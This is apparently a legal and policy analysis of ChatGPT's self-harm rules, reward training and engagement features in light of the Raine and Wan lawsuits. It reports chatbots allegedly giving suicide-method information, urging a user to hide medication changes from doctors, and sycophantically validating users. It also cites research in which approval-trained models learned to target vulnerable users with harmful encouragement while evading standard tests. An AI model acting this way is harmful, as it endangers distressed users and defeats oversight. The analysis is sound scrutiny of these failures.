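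This warning, which OpenAI published two months before Adam died, states the over-serving reading in the company's own words. It shows that OpenAI knew about the risk, which matters for negligence, but it doesn't establish that obedience produced any particular reply. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) keeps the warning almost unchanged.

None of the three categories clearly covers a model that its developer has trained to hold people's attention. OpenAI addressed that possibility in September 2025, a few weeks after the Raines sued, with a section called "No other objectives". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualification is reasonable, because some long conversations help people. But OpenAI must then decide which time is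 beneficial, and as Kleinberg and his co-authors showed, it can't determine that from the length of a session.

### Reasons for telling a model to stay

OpenAI gave other reasons for its revisions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), its announcement of the February version, which emphasises customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom. OpenAI wrote that it wanted no topic ruled out in advance, provided the model does no serious harm. The announcement doesn't mention suicide, so it gives no specific reason for moving the self-harm rule. Respect for autonomy would still explain why OpenAI allowed discussion of suicide and let users override some of its guidance.

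A wish not to abandon people better explains the instruction to stay. OpenAI told the model to convey that the user is not alone. Its examples of bad replies to a user who says they might kill themselves include one that changes the subject and one that says the model is not a therapist, then gives a crisis line. OpenAI apparently wanted the model to acknowledge the person's distress before referring them elsewhere.

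Clinical reasoning supports that much. As Ni and Yang argued, an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection and put someone off seeking help elsewhere. Crisis counsellors listen without judging and don't hang up because a caller mentions suicide. They also find out whether the caller has a plan and how immediate the danger is, and they bring up help again if the caller refuses it. The February text doesn't explicitly ask the model to do any of this. OpenAI's default instead tells the model to help the user feel heard and explore their experience "rather than focusing on 'fixing' the problem".

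A crisis-line counsellor may also be able to send someone to the caller. ChatGPT could not, and OpenAI treats it as overstepping for the chatbot to say it is contacting the police, even in an example where a prowler is outside the user's home. Staying in the conversation is therefore less useful from a chatbot than from a counsellor, unless the chatbot keeps trying to involve a person who can act. The October and December 2025 revisions moved towards this by protecting users' ties to other people and encouraging teenagers to involve adults they trust.

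A company that only wanted longer sessions would have no reason to ban changing the subject, since a cheerful new topic might keep an unhappy user chatting longer. It would have even less reason to tell the model to recommend a counsellor or a phone line. The instruction never to quit the conversation does fit the engagement explanation, but the passage as a whole looks more like an incomplete attempt at crisis support than a way to prolong use.

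OpenAI would benefit from producing clinicians' advice from before May 2024, but the experts it names publicly came later. OpenAI credits mental health experts with guiding a model update in October 2025, and its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the rules for under-18s. Neither consultation shows why OpenAI originally told its model to stay in the conversation.

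### Song lyrics, self-harm and medication

The plaintiffs compare OpenAI's handling of self-harm with its handling of copyright. They argue that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a protected song, so OpenAI must know how to make it refuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines' original complaint alleged that OpenAI blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

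In May 2024 OpenAI made both the copyright rule and the self-harm ban impossible for users to override, and in February 2025 it gave both the highest rank, so the comparison of written rules doesn't work for Adam's case. The two rules have different examples of a good reply. A user who asks for lyrics gets a one-sentence refusal, while a user who asks about suicide methods gets a refusal followed by crisis resources and an offer to keep talking. The obvious clinical reason is that someone who is refused lyrics is unlikely to be in danger afterwards.

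The allegation about blocking technology is more serious because it concerns enforcement. If copyright refusals held up over hundreds of messages while self-harm refusals did not, OpenAI would have to explain why. Part of the reason could be technical, since software can compare a reply with known lyrics, but whether information about the body is dangerous often depends on who is asking and why. Part could also be commercial, since OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and record companies and publishers sue. A company that guarded against those lawsuits more carefully than against users' deaths would have put its own interests first, and a jury might punish it severely for that. But its motive would have been to avoid liability rather than to keep people chatting.

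Bowen Wan's parents make the same comparison for medication, where the written ranks do differ. According to IBTimes UK, their complaint alleges that GPT-4o gave their daughter a day-by-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication, without any doctor's approval. It allegedly told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it. She died on 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The family argues that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" and could have prevented her death by blocking prescription advice. OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court when the article appeared.

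The February 2025 text puts the copyright rule at Platform level and the rule on legal, medical and financial advice one level down, at Developer. A business building on OpenAI's models can override a Developer-level rule, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can't, because user instructions rank lower. The family argues, as IBTimes UK reports, that OpenAI let users override its medical guidance, but the ranking doesn't allow that. The lower rank for advice would make sense if OpenAI wanted to let a hospital, for example, build a tool that gives firmer advice. OpenAI's summaries of its revisions between then and Wan's death mention no change to this ranking.

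The alleged schedule would therefore have broken OpenAI's rules as they stood, which required the model to inform users without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. It may also have broken a Platform rule against advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong, since a plan to stop seizure medication arguably qualifies.

OpenAI had a top-ranked rule against enabling self-harm, and ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam method information anyway. This is a problem for the Wans' claim that a top-ranked rule would have saved their daughter. Moving medical advice up one level might have led OpenAI to train and test the model more strictly on it, but without that work, the move would have changed the document and not the model's behavior.

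The Wan allegations partly support both readings. If she wanted to stop her medication and ChatGPT obliged, it over-served her. The advice to hide the plan from her doctors cut her off from people who might have intervened, so it is more like the replies that discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother. The logs are needed to tell whether ChatGPT volunteered that advice or agreed with something she had already decided.

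### What a written rule can prove

OpenAI's written rules record what the company says it wants from its models, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "a target for where we want model behavior to go" and says it usually writes the document to be zero to three months ahead of its current models. It says models can depart from the text because training lags behind a revision, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, or misses rare situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in unfamiliar conversations. A suicidal teenager's months of confiding in a chatbot are very unlike a short training example.

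*SpecEval* (2025), an outside study of how closely models follow their developers' published specifications, also reports that significant discrepancies remain. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version of its specification, it acknowledged that early tests showed considerable room for improvement, though compliance was much better than in the previous May. So the written rules don't prove what ChatGPT did, whether OpenAI cites the self-harm ban as evidence that the chatbot refused Adam or his family cites the instruction to stay in the conversation as the reason a particular reply kept him talking.

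The rules are better evidence about responsibility. OpenAI says that publishing how it wants its models to behave helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". By that standard, giving Adam information about suicide methods was a bug, because OpenAI's highest-level rules prohibited it. Easing off a referral when he objected was closer to a feature, because users could turn off the gentler encouragement to seek help, although the model still had to convey that help was available. If a jury accepts that distinction, OpenAI would have to defend the first behaviour as a failure of training and enforcement and the second as a choice.

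Evidence of motive is more likely to be in the drafts and the comments on them. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from across the company approve the final version. It says the teams that give input include product, safety, policy, legal and communications. If the company worked this way in 2024, somebody proposed the words "change or quit the conversation", and others probably discussed them. A comment from the product team about refusals shortening sessions would be strong evidence for the intentional-misconduct theory, while one from a clinician about callers who feel rejected would be strong evidence against it. The family's lawyers can request any such comments in discovery.

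## How training on user approval shapes replies

OpenAI's written rules influence ChatGPT only through training, where they compete with other signals, including how much people like a reply. A model trained on approval may become too obliging whether or not anyone at the company was thinking about how often users would return.

### From ratings to a habit of agreeing

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards the high-scoring ones.

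People can't score millions of replies by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to give each reply a score, r. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 55% if A's score is 0.2 higher.

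The reward model learns whatever the raters favour, including flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. It also summarises a mathematical analysis of when training makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if the agreeable replies the model already writes score higher on average than its other replies.

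Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from where it started, with a strength called β. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has only two possible replies to a prompt and at first gives each half the time. The optimal result under the penalty multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two replies' scores. If raters prefer the agreeable reply 55% of the time, giving a gap of 0.2, and β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model agrees 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a training method that prevents this increase in agreement while otherwise changing the result as little as possible.

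Thumbs-up buttons collect simpler data, because the user judges one reply instead of comparing two. Paid raters usually follow guidelines and judge someone else's conversation, but a user may be rating advice about their own life a few seconds after reading it, before they can know how it turns out.

### How a small change in weight changes the reply

Developers combine several signals, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets. In a simple version with two signals, the reward for a reply is

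R = (1 − w)Q + wA

where Q is the reply's quality as judged by trained raters, A is the approval expected from users, and w is the weight on approval, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a distressed user writes that they have decided to stop telling their mother how bad they feel because it only upsets her. The replies and scores in this table are illustrative.

| Reply | Quality (Q) | Approval (A) | Reward if w = 0.25 | Reward if w = 0.30 |
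|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That makes sense. You're protecting her, and you can always talk to me." | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.675 | **0.690** |
| "I can see you want to protect her. I'd still like someone close to you to know. Shall we work out what to say?" | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.700** | 0.680 |

The reply that encourages the user to tell someone scores 0.20 higher on quality than the other reply but 0.50 lower on approval. With a weight of w on approval, it has the higher total score only if 0.20(1 − w) is greater than 0.50w, which requires w to be below about 0.29. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.30 therefore reverses the result. Someone at the company could make that small change without anyone deciding that the model should help a user hide their distress, perhaps because users then give better ratings to conversations about recipes and homework.

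The validating reply gives users what they said they wanted and also a reason to come back, but the formula has no term for future use. A developer might raise w because approval shows that users are satisfied or because it predicts that they will return, and the model would learn the same reply either way. The weight therefore isn't evidence of the developer's motive, although a record of why staff chose that weight might be.

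### An approval signal chosen partly for retention

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained versions of the company's Llama model to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts because they were clearly positive, common enough to train on, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, which they measured using signals such as retention and engagement.

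The team checked that correlation among new users. When the share of replies that a person hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower for thumbs-down ratings. The team controlled for some differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. But someone who already liked the chatbot might both heart its replies and return, so the hearts may not have caused the return visits.

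Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding all three for every reply, so the formula above only approximates the method. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores also fell. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

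The heart-based reward model also sometimes scored justified refusals too low, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. This fault matters for conversations about suicide. The team tried to filter such examples out of the training data, with little success, and then relied on the separate safety score to counteract the problem. A developer who trains on approval therefore needs a strong safety signal just to keep the refusals the model already makes.

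The team had chosen hearts partly because they predicted retention, but training on them made the model more likely to end conversations, probably because people often heart farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye when the user had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one sample, the baseline reply and the one with higher predicted approval both asked an unhappy user whether they would like to talk. The baseline reply ended by asking what was on their mind, while the other ended by offering support resources.

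If thumbs-up ratings affected ChatGPT in the same way, they wouldn't explain its frequent offers to continue. However, people may give a thumbs-up at other points in a conversation, and Meta's team did not report how long people stayed or how often they returned during its trial. The team's work shows that one large developer considered retention when choosing an approval signal, and that a model can learn to please people in ways that shorten their conversations.

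### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. By its own account, the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

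OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it added that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

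That explanation matches the worked example, in which giving approval more weight leaves less weight for quality. But OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, and it said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory of past conversations would give a model more material to agree with.

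The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI ran standard evaluations, then an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

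OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had instructed its model in the Model Spec not to be sycophantic, yet none of the tests it ran before release tracked sycophancy. A model might decline to give information about suicide methods and still agree with a distressed person that nobody at home would understand.

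These posts are unsworn, but they contain admissions that OpenAI had reason to avoid. They support the over-serving reading more directly than anything in OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit, because in them the company accepts that its own training, rather than a user's misuse, made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI doesn't explain in the posts what part return visits played in the decision to launch.

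### Return rates and the choice of version

In November 2025, a New York Times investigation supplied some of that missing information. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The version that staff called HH stood out because, according to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

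OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. One member told the reporters that the team thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by that April.

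OpenAI's posts are consistent with this account. The company lists "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures but doesn't mention return rates when it explains the launch. If the employees are right, OpenAI released a version that brought people back more often after one of its teams had objected that the model did too much to keep users talking. This account is the best public evidence so far that an OpenAI product decision served the company's interest in engagement.

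This account has limits as proof of motive. The employees were not under oath, and the article does not reproduce the test results or the Slack messages. Users also preferred HH's replies, so a company that cared only about pleasing them would have chosen the same version. Stronger evidence would be a case where users preferred one version but returned more often to another. OpenAI tested several versions, so its records of the ones it rejected might contain such a case, and the plaintiffs could request those records in discovery.

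Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that return visits show "ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The well-meaning platform in Kleinberg and his co-authors' model would reason the same way. Model Behavior's objection weakens this defence because it gave managers reason to suspect that return visits measured something other than usefulness. Lange would call it disloyal to ignore such a warning in order to protect engagement.

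OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH is some evidence against disloyalty to users, since the company gave up a version that people had returned to more often. But many users had publicly mocked the update, so OpenAI also had its reputation to protect. The version it restored, a late-March one that staff called GG, was apparently sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. This was a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy that did not depend on longer conversations.

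### What the update can and can't explain

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the HH update, so HH cannot explain his case. GG might have written some of the replies he received in his last two weeks, but ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods on 21 March, probably before GG's release. HH also explains little about the users who died later, because it was available for only about four days. GG is more relevant to their cases because it became the default version again.

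Approval ratings may still have influenced the versions Adam used, but OpenAI's posts leave this unclear. In its April post, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In its May post, it says the update added a reward signal based on those ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, for example to choose sample replies for training.

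To settle whether a thumbs-up reward shaped the replies Adam saw, his family's lawyers would need the training records for each version of GPT-4o he used from September 2024. Even without that reward, those versions could have learned to agree with users from the choices of paid raters. The April update shows that OpenAI's methods could produce a model that validates people too readily, but not that the same reward produced Adam's replies from ChatGPT.

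### How people judge sycophantic replies

Independent experiments confirm that people like being agreed with, even when it worsens their judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 language models with people. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

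A further test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including self-harm, deception and irresponsibility. Excluding neutral and ambiguous replies, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. This rate covers all the types of action together, so it isn't an estimate of how often chatbots approve of self-harm.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

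| Outcome, sycophantic compared with disapproving replies | Imagined disputes | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were more likely to use the model again for similar questions, but they became less inclined to apologise or put things right. In the live chat, their stated likelihood of using the model again rose by about 13%, or 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

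These results support both readings' explanations of why a developer would want users' approval, but they don't show which reason matters more. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", which goes slightly further than their data, because they asked people about their intentions after one session and did not track who came back. In the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, some tactics kept people talking longer but made them more inclined to abandon the app. HH's reported A/B results would help because they concern actual return visits, but outsiders can't examine them.

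The experiments also had no neutral condition. When the team tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement, so the team compared validation with outright disapproval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of being scolded. A counsellor would rarely call a distressed person's conduct "morally unacceptable", and a warm reply that didn't endorse the person's plan might have been rated as highly as a sycophantic one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in an earlier preprint (2025) that the live study used fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. People in a suicidal crisis might respond differently, but nobody tested this, for good ethical reasons.

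If warmth and endorsement can be separated, developers may not have to choose between a model people like and one that serves their welfare. In the worked example, the better reply lost because it scored only 0.40 for approval. A kinder version that scored 0.70 would win at either weight, so approval training would teach the model to give the safer advice kindly. Approval training goes wrong when users dislike the advice however it is phrased, as they may when they have already decided what to do.

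### Models trained on approval alone

An older set of experiments, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when approval is the whole reward (w = 1). The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of their settings. Another language model played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The team trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

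In a therapy-like test, simulated users described a harmful urge, such as using drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged these urges. In a more realistic version of the test, most users rewarded sound advice. Only 2% rewarded encouragement, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful urges, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. It could do this even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible, as long as something in the text distinguished them from other users.

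Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour, as the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse on them than the original. The behaviour persisted even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

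In the therapy result, the chatbot learned to endanger vulnerable users because they approved of what it told them, which is the simplest form of over-serving. A pursuit of longer conversations can't explain this, because each conversation consisted of one message and one reply and the reward did not depend on length. A developer could therefore cause the same harm without wanting to keep users talking.

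In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and had not asked for encouragement. Those who tried it felt good at first and rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users towards trying it. Training on approval can therefore teach a model to steer people as well as obey them.

That slightly weakens the inference from ChatGPT's unrequested advice to Adam, though the advice still favours the engagement reading. ChatGPT opposed his expressed wish when it pleaded with him not to leave evidence where his family might find it, which counted against over-serving. But training on approval might teach a model to favour secrecy if people who confide only in a chatbot tend to rate it well, even if nobody rewards longer conversations. Williams and colleagues did not test for this, and they call their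 own setting with undecided users unrealistic.

There are other reasons for caution in applying these results to ChatGPT. The models tested were much smaller than commercial ones, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). No real person gave feedback. OpenAI also combines approval with other rewards, which could prevent the worst behaviour if they carry enough weight. Still, the experiments show that good average scores can conceal harm to a small group. An A/B test in which most people were happy with HH would be poorly suited to finding such a group.

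### Whether longer-term approval would be better

After the April update, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could correct for replies that users like at first but later regret, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Asking users weeks later whether a conversation helped them would come closer to measuring welfare, though it would miss those who have died. If OpenAI instead counts whether people still use ChatGPT, it is training on retention, and would count a lonely person who can't stop using it as satisfied.

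Even lasting approval can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested. Fortune (2026) reports that they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. They had wanted GPT-4o's manner for months. Some of them may have been better off with it and others may have become dependent on it, but both groups would have given it a thumbs-up.

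OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway, which is some evidence that the company would disappoint loyal users for other reasons, possibly including safety. The evidence is weak because OpenAI said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. Fortune puts that at roughly 100,000 people, too few for their departure to affect overall usage much.

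## Product features, revenue and the internal record on engagement

The plaintiffs also blame product features that affect every conversation, however OpenAI trained the model. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* singles out memory, a human-like manner, pressure to keep talking and constant availability. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* points out that memory and an agreeable tone also help make ChatGPT useful every day. A feature is evidence that OpenAI put engagement first only if it increases use and OpenAI built or kept it for that reason.

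### Memory, manner, closing questions and availability

OpenAI told users that memory would make ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat" by saving their details and preferences for later conversations. A student, for example, wouldn't have to explain twice which course they are taking. Memory also gives customers a reason to stay with OpenAI, since they would have to start from nothing with a rival. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam left it on. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT built a psychiatric profile of him and used it to keep him engaged.

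Memory could also have made ChatGPT safer for Adam, because it could have used a record of a suicide attempt to respond more carefully in the next conversation. The lawyers allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore this evidence and treat his intent as innocent each time. If they are right, stored details made the replies more personal but not more cautious. That would be a serious fault, but it could result from poor coordination between the people who built memory and those who built safeguards.

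ChatGPT's human-like manner, including phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you", makes the product easier to talk to and can comfort someone who is upset. It may also make people fond of the product, which helps OpenAI keep them as users. The lawyers quote a stronger line, "I'll be here—same voice, same stillness, always ready", and argue that no human could promise as much. They also argue that teenagers are especially likely to mistake such language for real care.

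ChatGPT often ends a reply with a question or an offer, which can suggest a useful next step and also makes another message more likely. The lawyers cite replies in which ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and added, "I'm here if you want to talk more." They treat the invitation as evidence that OpenAI put session length before safety. But the information about methods was the dangerous part, and a refusal followed by the same invitation would have matched OpenAI's example of a good reply.

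The lawyers also count one of ChatGPT's last messages to Adam as continued engagement. In it, ChatGPT asked him to talk before he did "anything final" and asked what he was feeling. A crisis counsellor would try to delay someone in much the same way. The question would have prolonged the session, but it was also among the few things in that exchange that might have helped him. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people use ChatGPT less without its closing questions.

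Constant availability is the weakest evidence of motive, since software runs at all hours unless someone restricts it. Adam's sessions often continued past 2 a.m., when he had few people to talk to. Access at that hour could help a lonely user through a bad night, but it could also keep a teenager awake and make ChatGPT his main confidant. OpenAI decided whether to interrupt long sessions, and it began showing break reminders on 4 August 2025, nearly four months after Adam died.

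### What OpenAI and MIT measured

The human-like manner is the only one of these features that has had something close to a direct test. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to ordinary text, a voice instructed to be professional, or a voice instructed to be emotionally expressive. They gave some participants personal topics to discuss, gave others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose their own. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

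| Version of ChatGPT | Average minutes per day | Replies that software classed as empathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | 47% |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 29% |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 43% |

The two voices are the best comparison, because people spoke to both. Those with the engaging voice spent 0.6 minutes a day longer, or about 11%, than those with the other voice. The gap between voice and text was larger, but it could partly reflect the difference between speaking and typing. The text version gave the most empathetic replies but was used for the least time, so empathy alone doesn't seem to make people stay.

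The study probably understates how much an engaging manner can affect a few people. OpenAI and MIT paid participants $100 to complete it, and most aimed only for the daily minimum. An average difference of 36 seconds is also compatible with a much larger effect on a small group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports that the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, but that tenth is only about 98 people spread across nine conditions.

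Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after the team accounted for their starting scores. Nobody assigned them to use it longer, so the study can't show that the extra time caused this. People whose month was going badly might have turned to ChatGPT more.

At equal daily use, people with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than people using text. This offers OpenAI only limited reassurance, because the voice itself increased daily use, and comparing people at equal use leaves out any harm from the extra minutes. The advantage of both voices over text also shrank as daily use rose.

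Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary users by running automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of these users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. For a small group, they became more frequent over time, but the team could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in the users' lives had caused the increase.

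Neither study can show how the memory feature affects users, because OpenAI left it on in both text and voice conversations and the researchers had no group without it. The platform study's lead author worked for OpenAI, and outsiders can't check the study's private conversation data. The findings are still useful, because the company had little to gain from reporting that its heaviest users were lonelier.

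### Adam Raine's rising use

The family's lawyers give several figures for Adam's use, which don't all measure the same thing.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Chats" per day | A few dozen in January 2025 | More than 300 by April |
| Time per day | Under one hour in December 2024 | An average of 3.7 hours by March |
| Messages Adam sent | None given | Over 300 in a single day in his final weeks |
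| Messages in both directions | None given | Eventually more than 650 per day |

The figures of 300 and 650 can both be right, since 325 messages from Adam and 325 replies from ChatGPT would make 650. But the lawyers appear to give 300 as his normal daily rate by April in one passage, and give it as the total for a single day in another. Sending that many messages every day would be a different situation from doing so once, and OpenAI's logs could show which happened.

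Even so, 3.7 hours a day is extreme. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged just under 28 minutes a day, about an eighth of that. The trial's participants were paid adults using new accounts, but the comparison suggests that findings about average users may not apply well to Adam.

The lawyers also allege a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language, but Adam's total messages rose too. If his starting total of "a few dozen" means 30, the total also rose tenfold, so the proportion about self-harm barely changed. If it means 60, the total rose fivefold and the proportion doubled, which would show that the conversations had become darker as well as longer. He was in greater danger in either case.

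The lawyers attribute the increase to OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025. Their earlier figures come from December and January and their later ones from March and April, so they don't show whether his use rose before or after that date. If weekly figures showed a jump in mid-February, a product change would be a more plausible cause, although the model he used may not yet have been trained on the new text.

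Worsening distress explains when Adam's use rose better than most of the features do. In December, ChatGPT was already human-like and available at night, but he used it for less than an hour a day. He had told it that autumn that his dog and his grandmother had recently died and that he felt nothing. The preparations and attempts he described came in March and April, when the lawyers' figures for his use are highest. Memory is a partial exception, because its effect could grow as it stored more about him.

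But distress doesn't explain why he talked about it so much with ChatGPT. By late March, ChatGPT was discouraging him from confiding in his mother. Distress may have led him to start the conversation, and ChatGPT's replies may then have given him reasons not to talk to anyone else. OpenAI could test this by comparing equally distressed users who had memory on or off, or who used different versions of GPT-4o.

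### What kind of use makes money

Adam subscribed to ChatGPT Plus for a flat monthly fee. A user who sends 300 messages in a day pays the same fee as one who sends three, but costs OpenAI roughly 100 times as much to answer if the messages are of similar length. OpenAI would therefore have made more money from Adam's subscription if he had used ChatGPT less and kept paying. This counts against the simplest version of the engagement reading, in which longer sessions directly bring in money.

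The company benefits when people return. Someone who subscribes for a year pays twelve times as much as someone who leaves after a month, and a free user who forms a habit may subscribe later. A large, growing audience also helps a company raise money. The lawyers point out that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in less than a year after it launched GPT-4o, and attribute this to the model's emotional hold on users. The valuation could have risen for many other reasons, including the quality of the technology.

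OpenAI was gaining users quickly, and that growth did not require anyone to spend longer on ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues put the total at more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying on 4 August that ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million weekly users that week, four times the figure a year earlier.

A count of daily users doesn't rise when one person's sessions get longer. Adam counted as one daily user when he sent a few dozen messages, and he would still have counted as one when he sent 300. If OpenAI was pursuing daily use, it wasn't measuring the very long conversations of his last months, but they could still have been a side effect. Features that give most people a ten-minute daily habit may give a lonely or suicidal person a four-hour one.

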